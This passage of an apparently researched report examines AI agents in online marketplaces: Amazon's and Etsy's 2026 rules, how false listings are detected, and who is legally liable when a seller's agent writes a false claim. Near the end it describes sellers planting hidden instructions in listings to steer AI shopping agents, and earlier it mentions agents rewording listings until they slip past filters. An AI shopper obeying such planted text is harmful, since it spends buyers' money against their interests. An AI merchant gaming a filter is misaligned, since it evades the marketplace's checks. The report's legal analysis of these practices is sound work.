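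It is also unclear which software counts as an agent. In the replies to Amazon's notice, one seller asked about a program that collects new orders and sends back tracking numbers, and another about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* (2026) found no official answer to the reimbursement question and no stated level of automation at which software becomes an agent. Vendors can't escape a broad definition by claiming that their products aren't really AI, but it also leaves sellers with harmless software unsure whether they comply.

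According to the same article, Amazon can restrict an agent's access without having specified a threshold or a procedure. An importer who depends on an outside agent to answer customers could suddenly lose that service and might not learn why.

The March changes also prohibit sellers and developers from using Amazon's materials to train or improve AI models. This probably protects Amazon's data more than it protects buyers, but it could help buyers too. El and Zou found evidence that training a model on winning sales pitches can make it somewhat less truthful. A vendor who trained a model this way on Amazon's listings and sales data might now break the contract, depending on how broadly Amazon interprets "materials".

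### Separate rules for shopping bots

An AI shopper has no seller account, so the sellers' contract doesn't bind it. Amazon has used other means against these agents. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that agents in the company's Comet browser had covertly accessed the marketplace. According to PPC Land, Amazon also blocked AI bots from reading its pages in 2025, while Shopify and other competitors were more permissive.

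An AI merchant can be subject to both sets of rules. It is a seller agent when it edits the importer's listing, but Amazon may well treat it like any other bot when it opens public pages to read rivals' descriptions. One seller complained in a comment under the March notice that sellers can't even use software to check their own listings for errors Amazon has introduced. Blocking bots can therefore make it harder for sellers to keep their listings accurate.

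### Etsy's policy of October 2026

Etsy is a marketplace for handmade, vintage and custom goods, so buyers there care how a seller made an item as well as what it does. (The importer's kettle probably couldn't go on sale there at all, because Etsy bars resold generic cooking tools.) On 22 October 2026, James Ossman, Etsy's vice president of customer operations, announced new rules in a post titled "Creativity and Trust in the Age of AI". Rijo (2026), in *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing*, sets out what it requires:

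- Sellers must include at least one unaltered photo of the actual item against a real background. They may add AI-assisted images that accurately represent the item.
- Bots may not generate listings without human involvement.
- Sellers may not use AI to create functional guides, such as knitting patterns and recipes, and must show a real result made from the instructions.
- Sellers must still disclose when they used AI to create an item.

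The ban on AI-made guides is the strictest of these rules, since AI artwork is still allowed on the site. Artists may sell it if they "play a clear role in what they create", as EconoTimes' *Etsy Tightens Seller Rules to Bar AI-Generated Recipes and Patterns* (2026) quotes the company, but they can't call it handmade. The difference is when buyers can tell whether the product is any good. They can judge a digital print by looking at it, but may not discover that a crochet pattern is impossible to finish until they have spent $30 on yarn and two weekends crocheting.

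Morton's *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules* (2026) reports that sellers may not crop, resize or straighten the photo Etsy requires, or adjust its lighting. Phones adjust many photos automatically, and Etsy hasn't explained how it will tell those adjustments from deliberate ones. Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* (2026) describes some exceptions. Sellers who print original designs on standard mugs may show a mock-up. Those who make items to order must show real pieces made earlier, and those who sell digital files must show a preview of the file.

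Etsy's *Listing Image Requirements* of July 2024 already required sellers to use their own photos of the actual product, not renderings or stock photos, with some exceptions. Only the ban on editing and the requirement for a real background are new. So when buyers saw AI pictures of crocheted animals that no pattern could produce, the main problem was probably poor enforcement.

### What Etsy left open

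Rijo notes that Ossman's post gives no date on which the requirements take effect. It also doesn't specify a transition period, the penalties for individual violations or how existing listings will be treated. According to Radar Digital, Etsy may remove a listing that breaks the rules, and a seller may have to refund a buyer who receives something materially different from what the listing showed. It is unclear whether penalties increase with repeat violations.

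The rule about human involvement is even vaguer. The updated policy calls for individual prompting, curation and creative input for each item, but Morton finds no statement of how much is enough. Etsy also still supports outside software that creates listings or copies them from other marketplaces, and it is unclear whether the rule covers such software.

If an agent drafts 500 listings for printed mugs overnight and the seller clicks "approve" 500 times in the morning, a person was involved, but hardly in a creative way. Etsy can see when the listings were published, but not how carefully the seller reviewed them. At five minutes of attention per item, 500 listings would take about 42 hours. A shop that publishes that many in one morning has either saved up finished drafts or skipped most of the work, and Etsy could reasonably ask the seller which it was.

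Etsy's AI disclosure rule applies to the item for sale but not to its description. A potter who makes a teapot by hand and has an agent write the description has nothing to disclose, even if the agent falsely claims the glaze is lead-free. That claim would break the rule against misleading buyers, but only after someone noticed it could the rule be enforced. For artwork, disclosure addresses a real problem. Etsy told sellers that many active buyers can't tell which items involve AI, and that this is among the top three reasons they don't shop there more.

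### How a marketplace finds a misleading listing

Checks begin when a seller opens an account. Asking for documents and bank details makes it harder for a banned seller to return, but it doesn't show what the seller will write. The kettle importer is a real business with a real address, so it would pass these checks.

Next, software screens the text and images. It is good at finding violations visible in the listing itself. For instance, Amazon's *Non-white background* requires the main image to have a pure white background (RGB 255, 255, 255), which a program can check by reading the pixels. If an image fails, Amazon may remove it or hide the listing from search until the seller supplies one that complies.

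Etsy's photo rule depends on how a picture was made, which the image itself doesn't show. An image generator can produce a convincing picture of an imaginary teapot on a kitchen table, including poor light and a slightly crooked horizon. The file's metadata may identify the camera or editing software, but a seller can remove it. Andrei Hagiu, who studies platform strategy at Boston University, told Sataua (2026), in *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy's handmade promise*, that working out how a product or image originated is costly and that "enforcement will inevitably be imperfect".

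(The two companies' photo rules also pull in opposite directions. A perfectly white background usually takes editing, so a seller on both sites will normally need two pictures of the same teapot.)

Automated screening of listing text for false claims is also limited. A program can spot "cures arthritis" in any description, but it can't check whether a kettle has a "steel interior" without a record of what the kettle is made of.

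A lot depends on buyers, who have the product in front of them. One buyer told Sataua about paying $4.38 for picnic-table plans from an Etsy shop. The instructions turned out to be for a different table, and a cedar industry group offered them free on its website. The photo belonged to a furniture company, which confirmed it had never given permission. The shop refunded the money. The buyer then tried to alert Etsy but could no longer reach support through the order, and the listing was still up about a year and a half after the purchase. Nobody knows whether AI was involved.

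A seller could make a business of selling misdescribed digital products and refunding only the buyers who object. If one buyer in ten objects and gets $4.38 back, the seller keeps the money from the other nine, and the digital file costs nothing to replace. To catch this, a marketplace would have to count "not as described" refunds as complaints and keep accepting reports after a refund.

Etsy has promised to make misleading AI images easier to report. According to Radar Digital, Etsy will at first use reports of possible AI misuse only to improve its detection systems, and they won't automatically lead to action against the seller. This protects honest sellers from rivals who file false reports, but a fake listing may stay up after a buyer reports it.

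### Seeds for plants that don't exist

Seed sellers can get past nearly all of these checks. In 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that listings on eBay, Amazon and Etsy showed AI-generated images of plants that do not exist.

A hypothetical listing offers seeds for a sky-blue sunflower. The account is genuine, the text contains no forbidden words, and the picture is sharp and well lit. Seeds arrive on time. The buyer sows them in April and sees a yellow sunflower in August, or nothing at all. By then, a 30-day return period has been over for months, and the early reviews praise the fast delivery. Some buyers will blame the weather or their own gardening. The marketplace relies on complaints, but few arrive, and only after the seller has had a full season of sales.

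A gardener could have rejected the listing in a few seconds. So could software that compared the name and picture with a list of known varieties, though it would sometimes flag a real new variety. This kind of fabrication is fairly easy to detect because the attribute is impossible for any product of its type. A false claim that a kettle has a keep-warm function is harder to detect, since many kettles have one.

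Morton reports that Etsy's new rules require seed listings to include an unedited photo of something grown from the product. This helps if sellers are afraid to break the rule or can't fake the photo, but a seller could pass off an AI image of a blue sunflower as the required photo. Asking suspicious sellers for a short video of the plant, or for pictures from several angles, would make faking harder, though probably only for a limited time as video generators improve.

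### Honest sellers whose listings come down

Stricter screening catches more false listings, but it also catches more true ones. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Sellers Feel Caught Between Dropshippers and Enforcers* describes the comments under a 2025 livestream in which Etsy's trust and safety executives spoke to sellers. Some sellers complained that mass-produced goods were everywhere. Others wrote that Etsy's bots had removed their listings and that they couldn't reach anyone to dispute the removals. One hoped to recover two listings for items that were "100% hand knit".

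That seller's hope depended on a new kind of appeal. Until then, Etsy had let sellers appeal only when it acted against a whole account, but the executives said it would begin testing appeals for single listings. A knitter with a small shop could lose most of the year's income if Etsy removed a best-selling hat in November, yet had no way to appeal because the account was still open. Under Etsy's Creativity Standards of June 2025, sellers still owe the listing fees on items that Etsy removes.

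Amazon has an appeal route called Seller Challenge. PPC Land reports that it gives sellers in the Account Health Assurance programme three challenges every six months and promises a response within 48 hours. That is enough for a shop with 20 products, but if the software wrongly flagged 1% of a seller's 1,000 listings, the seller would have ten decisions to dispute and would have to choose the three that mattered most, unless Amazon fixed the others in some other way.

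How often the automated systems make mistakes is unknown. EcomCrew's *Etsy calls itself human centered* quotes a guide for sellers claiming that they do so "constantly" and sometimes treat two nearly identical shops differently. Some sellers who complain will have broken a rule without realizing it, but the complaints do show that some sellers don't get an explanation they can act on. A seller who doesn't know what triggered a removal can't fix the problem, and an AI merchant in that position might reword the listing until it passes, learning what the filter detects but nothing about the product.

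Hagiu suggests separating permission to sell on Etsy from certification. This would presumably let Etsy reserve its costly checks for sellers who want a certificate, and be slower to remove everyone else.

### What removal counts leave out

Marketplaces often publish large totals, such as the 275 million reviews Amazon blocked in 2024 or the 700,000 seller accounts TikTok Shop closed in half a year. These totals are hard to interpret, as a comparison of two hypothetical marketplaces with a million listings each shows.

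| | Marketplace A | Marketplace B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading listings at the start | 22,000 | 100,000 |
| Misleading listings removed | 19,000 | 12,000 |
| Honest listings removed by mistake | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| **Published removals** | **20,000** | **20,000** |
| Misleading listings still up | 3,000 | 88,000 |

Marketplaces A and B could both truthfully announce 20,000 removals. After those removals, a shopper who opens a random listing has about a 0.3% chance of being misled on A and about a 9% chance on B. Two in five of the sellers who lost a listing on B had done nothing wrong.

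A rising total is also ambiguous, as it was with Trustpilot's removals of fake reviews. With listings, it can also mean that the same sellers kept reposting the ones that were removed. An AI merchant makes this more likely, since it can reword and repost a rejected listing within a minute. A false listing removed after 5,000 sales also counts the same as one removed on its first day, although the earlier removal protects far more buyers.

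To show how well its rules work, a marketplace could have people check a random sample of live listings, and it could publish the share they found misleading. It could also publish how many units sellers sold through each removed listing and how many appeals they won. The number of successful appeals would understate mistaken removals, because some honest sellers give up.

### Commission and the marketplace's own AI

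A marketplace loses income when it removes a listing that sells. Wahba (2026, *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings*) reports that Etsy's revenue was $692.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, on sales of $2.65 billion. Etsy therefore took in about 26 cents from commission, advertising and other services for each dollar that buyers spent. At that average rate, the $4.38 picnic-table plans brought Etsy about $1.14.

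But misleading listings also cost Etsy money if they drive buyers away. Etsy had 86.5 million active buyers at the end of 2025 and earned an average of around $8 from each per quarter, or $32 a year. If more than about one in 28 people who bought the plans stopped using Etsy for a year, Etsy would have earned more by removing the listing. This estimate uses averages, and the fees on a very small sale may differ. The buyer in this case became much more reluctant to shop there.

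Etsy makes a similar argument in its own defence. Its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, told sellers that "our success is tied to yours", because the business depends on buyers who come for what sellers make. Etsy's active buyers had fallen from a peak of about 93 million in 2023, and Wahba partly blames AI art and bot-made listings for the loss of trust. The number rose in the third quarter of 2026 for the first time in two years, but that quarter ended three weeks before Etsy announced its new AI rules, so the rules can't explain the increase.

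The argument applies only to deception that buyers discover. As Hagiu pointed out, a buyer can be happy with a product without knowing whether it was handmade. That buyer keeps using Etsy, which earns its share of the sale.

Marketplaces also supply some of the AI that writes the listings. Etsy offers sellers an optional tool that recommends new titles and can update several listings at once. Morton, in *Etsy Gives Guidance On Listing Best Practices*, explains that the tool works from the seller's current listing and that Etsy wants the most important traits, such as material, near the front of the title. If a listing wrongly describes a plated ring as solid silver, the tool could move that false claim to the front, where most shoppers will see it.

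Etsy says its tools support sellers and don't replace them, Digital Commerce 360 reports. Ossman adds that nearly 90% of Etsy's sellers run their shops alone, and that a blanket ban would treat help with tedious tasks the same as misrepresenting an item. This is a good reason to allow AI-generated titles, but a weaker reason to leave them unchecked. A marketplace that has the listing, the reviews and the reasons for returns could have its tool compare a claim with all three before repeating it.

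Amazon's position is awkward because it sells access to customers, offers its own seller agents and decides which competing agents to allow. PPC Land calls this an asymmetry. Amazon has since let sellers connect Anthropic's Claude to their accounts, which suggests that it isn't simply keeping rivals out, though it still sets the terms of their access.

Some Etsy sellers also distrust its AI plans because in October 2026 the company changed its terms of use to say that it and its partners could train AI on members' content. After sellers protested and some closed their shops, Goyal revised the terms. Sataua (2026) reports in *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* that under the new version, which takes effect on 16 December, Etsy and its partners may still train AI on what sellers upload, but not to create copies of their products. One of the sellers who left, Aaron Millard,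 a greeting card artist with 11,200 sales over eight years, deleted his shop a few weeks before Christmas and doesn't plan to return.

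## Who is legally responsible for a false listing written by an agent

A seller may lose a listing or an account for breaking a marketplace's rules, and misleading buyers may also be illegal, whether or not the marketplace notices.

Suppose the kettle importer also sells a $40 portable speaker. The product record gives its rating as IPX4, which means it withstands splashes but not immersion. An agent from a software company changes this to "waterproof" because the best-selling rivals use that word. The importer approves the draft and 60 others without reading them, and the marketplace publishes it. A buyer takes the speaker into a swimming pool, where it stops working.

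### The tests for deception

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under the test it has used since 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. A false claim that a product is "waterproof" easily meets both conditions, because a reasonable shopper has no cause to doubt it and the FTC presumes that express claims about a product matter to buyers.

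The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading actions and misleading omissions. A seller commits a misleading action by giving false information, or presenting true information deceptively, about something like the product's main characteristics. The information must be likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as buying, that they would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A misleading omission has the same effect by leaving out or hiding something the consumer needs to know. If the agent had written nothing about water but added a picture of the speaker floating in a pool, the importer could be liable for the picture and for leaving out the warning against immersion.

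Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 uses nearly the same tests but is stricter about listings that state a product and its price. If such a listing omits certain required information, such as the total price, a regulator doesn't have to show that the omission would have changed anyone's decision.

### Whether intent or care matters

None of these tests requires an intent to deceive. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian travel agency whose brochure described certain hotels as exclusive to it. The hotels had promised exclusivity by contract and then broken the promise. The court held that the false statement was a misleading practice even though the agency had been careful. In 2015 the same court held that a Hungarian cable company's mistake in giving one customer the wrong end date for a subscription also counted as a misleading practice. An agent's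 private messages to buyers can therefore break the law as easily as a listing can.

The FTC also expects sellers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. The importer could therefore break the law by calling the speaker waterproof based on a splash test, even if the speaker would survive the pool. Such a claim is close to what *Toolflation* counted as unsupported.

A trader's intent and care matter more for the consequences of a false listing than for who is responsible. In Britain, a misleading action can be a crime, but the trader has a defence if the cause was a mistake or somebody else's act and the trader took all reasonable precautions. An importer who approved 61 drafts without reading them would struggle to prove they had taken those precautions. China's Advertising Law makes advertisers responsible for the truth of their claims and bans content that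 deceives or misleads consumers. Buyers in China can also claim three times the price as extra compensation for fraud, which generally requires intent.

The buyer with the broken speaker may be able to rely on sales law instead of these rules. British and EU sales law require goods to match their description, and in most of the United States a factual description becomes a warranty. The importer owes the buyer a remedy under the sales contract whether a person or an agent wrote "waterproof". For a $40 product, a contract claim is usually the buyer's most practical option.

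### Whether the agent's words are the seller's

A seller might argue that the software made the false statement. Air Canada made this argument after its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and said it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot.

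In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers, who decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Rivers also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. On the same reasoning, a seller couldn't defend "waterproof" in a listing's title by pointing to "IPX4" in a table further down.

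The famous decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, has limited legal weight because a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts. In an email to fellow lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won, whereas the Austrian travel agency lost despite its care.

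Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016, in a case about ordinary software, that a seller on Amazon was responsible for an outdated recommended price on a product page, although only Amazon could change that figure. The seller had chosen to offer goods through a page that others could edit. A merchant who lets an agent edit a product page has more control over its content than that seller had.

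In a ruling reported in January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court held that a chatbot's promise did not bind the company behind it, but the case differs from that of a seller whose agent writes a false listing. The chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the chatbot was not a legal person. The company offered a general-purpose chatbot, wasn't selling places at the university, and had never authorized the chatbot to make such offers, while a seller who sets up an agent to write listings has authorized it to describe the goods.

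Regulators have mostly treated the matter as simple. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should train and test the agent, have someone with appropriate experience review its public statements regularly, and correct it quickly if, for example, it keeps giving people wrong information about a product's features. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but it shows sellers what the CMA will ask about, and a seller with no record of any review would struggle to answer.

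The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), released the same day, explains that recent British enforcement has depended on how a practice affects consumers' decisions, not on how new the technology is. Britain's digital regulators warn in the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* that agents may become "black boxes", and that a business risks breaching consumer law if it cannot explain its agent's decisions, such as refusing a refund.

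American judges have begun to attribute the actions of AI shopping agents to the people who use them. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The court was interpreting a computer-crime statute, so its ruling doesn't settle who makes the claims in a listing, but the reasoning would apply equally well to a seller's agent.

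### When the maker of the agent is liable

The software company didn't sell the speaker and has no contract with the buyer, but American law can still hold a business responsible for supplying others with the means to deceive. In 1922 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against Winsted Hosiery, which sold mostly cotton underwear labelled as wool. The shops knew this but their customers didn't, and the manufacturer was responsible for giving the shops a misleading label.

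An AI writing tool differs from that label because most of what it produces may be true. Under a narrow reading of the doctrine, a supplier is liable only if its product is itself deceptive or has no real use except deception. A broader reading includes suppliers who know, or should know, that customers are using an otherwise lawful tool to deceive. The FTC tried to apply the doctrine to Rytr, an AI writing tool, in a case about reviews, but later set aside its own order. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, had objected that the case would make a company liable merely because someone could misuse its product.

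That objection is strong for a general-purpose chatbot, because a developer who was liable for every false sentence customers request could hardly offer the tool. It is much weaker for a company selling a feature that copies rivals' attributes into a listing without checking the seller's own record. If the product also contained a competitive prompt like those in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the company would have caused the false claims more directly than the sellers who clicked "approve".

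The FTC can also use the ban on unfair practices, which can apply even if the supplier made no false statement. A company called Neovi ran a website where people could create cheques by entering a bank account number. It didn't properly check that the account belonged to the user, and fraudsters took advantage. In 2010, an appeals court held Neovi liable because it had kept the service running with good reason to expect the harm. A software company that receives 200 complaints about invented attributes and changes nothing might be in a similar position, though a wrongly described speaker does less damage than a forged cheque.

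The company that makes a seller's AI agent may also share some of the seller's legal duties. The EU directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting in a trader's name or on a trader's behalf. That clearly covers an advertising agency that runs a shop's listings. It is less clear that it covers a company whose software does the same work, since the company may never see the individual listing. In 2024, a US federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with a claim that Workday, whose software screens applications, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The case concerns discrimination rather than advertising, and the court decided only that the claim could go forward.

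Software companies are liable for what they say about their own products. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said tests had found it to be 53% accurate. A company that promises sellers "fully accurate listings" would likewise need evidence for that claim.

The importer may try to recover its losses from the software company, but contracts for such tools often limit compensation to the fees paid. If 500 buyers return their speakers for a full refund, the importer owes them $20,000. If the tool costs $50 a month and the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the company pays the importer at most $600. The importer therefore has more reason to check the listings than the company has to improve the agent.

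### What the marketplace answers for

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If the importer's agent wrote "waterproof", the law usually protects the marketplace, even after a buyer has complained.

The protection ends where the marketplace helps to create the content. The statute covers information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In 2008 an appeals court held that a flat-sharing site was partly responsible for discriminatory profiles because it had required users to answer discriminatory questions. If the importer types "speaker, IPX4" into the marketplace's own listing tool and the tool writes "waterproof", the marketplace's software has added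 the only false word in the listing, so the marketplace has a much weaker claim to protection. The marketplace would still have contributed to the text even if the importer also contributed by approving and publishing it.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects marketplaces from liability for information they host for others only while they don't know it is illegal, and once they know, they have to act quickly. They have no general duty to check every listing in advance. A buyer's report counts as knowledge if a careful operator could recognize the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A photo of the speaker's manual warning against immersion would probably be enough, but a complaint that a kettle takes slightly over three minutes to boil probably wouldn't.

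A marketplace can also lose the exemption by doing more than hosting. In a 2011 case between L'Oréal and eBay, the Court of Justice held that a marketplace takes an active role if it helps to optimize the presentation of particular offers or promotes them. This seems to describe an AI tool that rewrites sellers' titles. But in 2021 the court also held that a video platform doesn't acquire knowledge of illegal videos merely by indexing and recommending them automatically. A marketplace would argue that its listing tool is also automatic, but the comparison is not very good because the tool writes new text, while a recommendation leaves the video unchanged.

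Under consumer law, the exemption also doesn't apply if the page would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace itself, or a seller under its control, provides the product or the information. A page may create that impression if it shows the marketplace's recommendation badge next to the speaker but puts the importer's name in small print at the bottom.

Two recent decisions put more responsibility on marketplaces, though neither was about false descriptions. In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled that Amazon was legally a distributor of more than 400,000 hazardous items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, because it stored and shipped them for independent sellers. Amazon challenged the ruling in court. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled against the operator of a Romanian classifieds site where someone had posted a fake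 advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. It held that the operator couldn't use the hosting exemption to escape its duties under data protection law and should have identified sensitive advertisements before publishing them. A speaker listing normally contains no personal data, so the buyer can't rely on that ruling.

### Finding the seller

A buyer who can't find the importer will struggle to enforce a right against it. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires marketplaces to collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of high-volume sellers, meaning those with at least 200 sales of new goods and at least $5,000 in revenue within 12 months. Buyers are normally entitled to the name and address of a high-volume seller that takes in $20,000 or more a year. In September 2025 Temu agreed to pay $2 million in the FTC's first case under the act.

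An operator can stay below the threshold by selling under several identities. Five shops that each sell 190 speakers at $40 together make 950 sales and $38,000 in revenue, but none of them is a high-volume seller. The marketplace would have to discover that the same operator runs all five.

The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify traders however much they sell, though it exempts small marketplaces. Before a trader can offer anything to EU consumers, the marketplace must obtain the trader's name, address, contact details, identity document, payment account and any entry in a trade register. It must make its best efforts to check these details, and it must show buyers who the trader is. AliExpress's commitments to the European Commission, including those on tracing its traders, became binding in June 2025.

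China gives marketplaces a more direct incentive. A harmed buyer can claim compensation from a marketplace that can't provide the seller's real name, address and working contact details.

A name and address still don't help much if the seller is on another continent. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the EU's ban on unfair practices applies to any trader who targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based. But hardly anybody will sue abroad over $40, and a regulator can't easily collect a fine there. The marketplace can at least suspend the account and withhold money it hasn't yet paid out.

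### Whether product descriptions need an AI label

Transparency duties in the EU's AI Act began to apply in August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) covers both the new duties and the timetable as revised by the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the act. The duties that matter to an AI merchant depend on what it produces:

- People who chat with an AI agent must learn that it is an AI, unless this is obvious.
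- A visible label on AI-written text is compulsory only if the text informs the public about matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An ordinary description of a speaker isn't that kind of text.
- Companies that make text generators have to mark the output in a form that software can detect, with an exception for tools that merely assist with standard editing. A shopper won't see the mark, and it may not survive copying into a listing form.
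- Anyone who publishes an AI-generated image that resembles an existing object and could pass for authentic has to disclose that AI made it.

The importer can therefore publish the false word "waterproof" without a label, but would probably need one for a realistic AI picture of the speaker playing music underwater, because the act's definition of a deepfake includes objects as well as people.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, go further. They combine visible labels with marks hidden in file metadata, and they cover text as well as images, sound and video. People who publish AI-generated material through an online content service must declare it and use the service's labelling function. The service must check for hidden marks and warn users about suspected AI material. The rules are broad enough to cover product descriptions, although they were evidently written with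 social media in mind.

Neither set of rules would have helped the buyer at the pool much. A label shows that AI wrote the description, which will soon be true of most descriptions, including accurate ones. Britain relies on its general ban on misleading consumers, and the CMA advises businesses to disclose that they use an AI agent if knowing this might affect people's decisions. Knowing would more often matter to someone talking with an agent than to someone reading a list of features.

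### Text that misleads an AI shopper

These deception tests all refer to consumers. If an AI shopper chooses the speaker and the person who sent it never sees the listing, it is less clear whether the seller has misled a consumer. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for a Brussels think tank, argues that EU consumer law implicitly assumes a human buyer. The law protects people from manipulative web design but gives their agents no equivalent protection against planted instructions. In Britain, the law firm Linklaters raises the same problem in *Custobots and consumer law*, which asks whether the "average consumer" and "transactional decision" tests still fit when bots do the buying.

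The difficulty depends on the kind of text:

| Text in the listing | Is it false? | Would a person see it? | Is it unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Waterproof" | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| A hidden instruction to pick this speaker | No, because an instruction is neither true nor false | No | Probably, but not clearly as deception |
| A true title reworded to suit one model | No | Yes | Probably not |

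The false statement is the easiest case. The speaker doesn't match its description, so the buyer has the usual contract claim. The buyer's AI agent also chose the speaker on the buyer's behalf, and courts have long treated a false statement to a human agent as a statement to the person the agent represents. It would be odd for buyers to lose that protection because they used software instead of a person.

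English criminal law once had a similar gap, because courts doubted that anyone could deceive a machine. Parliament closed it with the Fraud Act 2006, which covers false representations made to a device designed to receive or respond to them. A legislature could amend consumer law in a similar way. But the Fraud Act applies only to people who act dishonestly, and it requires a false representation, which a hidden instruction may not contain.

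The American ban on unfair practices fits hidden instructions better than the ban on deception does. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Small losses can add up to a substantial injury. If hidden text leads 10,000 people to overpay by $6 each, they lose $60,000 in total. Consumers can't avoid text they can't see, and the text benefits neither them nor competition. In Europe, the general ban on practices that violate professional diligence and distort consumers' economic behaviour might work similarly. The seller would object that the text distorted what the software did and didn't affect any consumer's judgement.

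Sellers have a better argument against liability when their statements are true. An AI shopper's choices can change with a model update, as they did in the mock shop, so a seller can't reasonably be expected to know which word order will mislead the next version. The company that provides the AI shopper can test and fix it. If sellers were liable for every quirk, that company would have less reason to do so, and honest sellers might hesitate to improve their listings.

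A seller's agent can test 300 wordings on the same model before publishing one. A seller who deliberately searches for wording that makes the model overlook a cheaper, identical product knows what that wording does. A court could ask whether a reasonably designed AI shopper would have been misled, as it now asks about a reasonable consumer. But nobody knows what such a shopper would be, because models differ so much in how well they resist manipulation.

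### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, and *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force. The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 EU countries. It would carry over the bans on misleading actions and omissions, so the importer's "waterproof" claim would still be unlawful.

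The new provisions on AI agents mostly concern agents that buy. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (those above a certain price, for example) or none. Whatever the consumer had chosen, the agent would have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a product, or any other conflict of interest with the merchant, and ask for confirmation. Legal 500 describes this as "making autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". The rule would reveal that a seller had paid the agent's provider for a recommendation, but not that a seller had obtained one for free by planting an instruction in the listing.

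Other parts of the proposal could help with planted text. The recitals state that consumers keep their rights when they use an agent, even one that acts entirely on its own, which supports treating a misled agent as a misled consumer. The proposal also bans online interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", but that wording again refers to consumers, not their software. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) list AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal's level of protection still needs careful study. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes several of the measures but argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

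Busch would also build consumers' rights into the technical protocols that shopping agents and shops use to communicate. For the speaker, a shop might have to send the water rating in a fixed field, separate from the sales text. The importer's agent could still enter a false rating, but that would be a specific claim that the AI shopper could store with the order. Without such a record, a buyer may be unable to prove what the listing contained at the time of purchase, because the seller's agent can change it a minute later.

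## What the law says about reviews and replies, and how it is enforced

General deception law covers almost anything a seller tells buyers, but several countries also have specific rules on reviews. These are easier to enforce because they ban particular practices, so a regulator doesn't have to show that each one misleads people. However, they can leave out other deceptive practices, including most false replies to genuine reviews.

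In the United States, the main source of law on reviews is the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in force since October 2024. Since May 2022, the European Union's blacklist of practices that are always unfair has also covered reviews. Britain followed in April 2025. The regulator doesn't have to show that a blacklisted practice affected anyone's decision.

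| Conduct | United States | Knowledge needed for a US violation | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or selling a fake review | Banned by the rule | None | Blacklisted |
| Buying a fake review of one's own product | Banned by the rule | Knew or should have known it was fake | Blacklisted |
| Moving reviews to a different product | General deception law only | None | Probably blacklisted |
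| Hiding negative reviews | Banned by the rule if the shop implies that it shows most or all reviews | None | Blacklisted if the result misleads |
| Threatening a reviewer | Banned by the rule if the aim is to prevent or remove a review | None for most threats | General law on aggressive practices |
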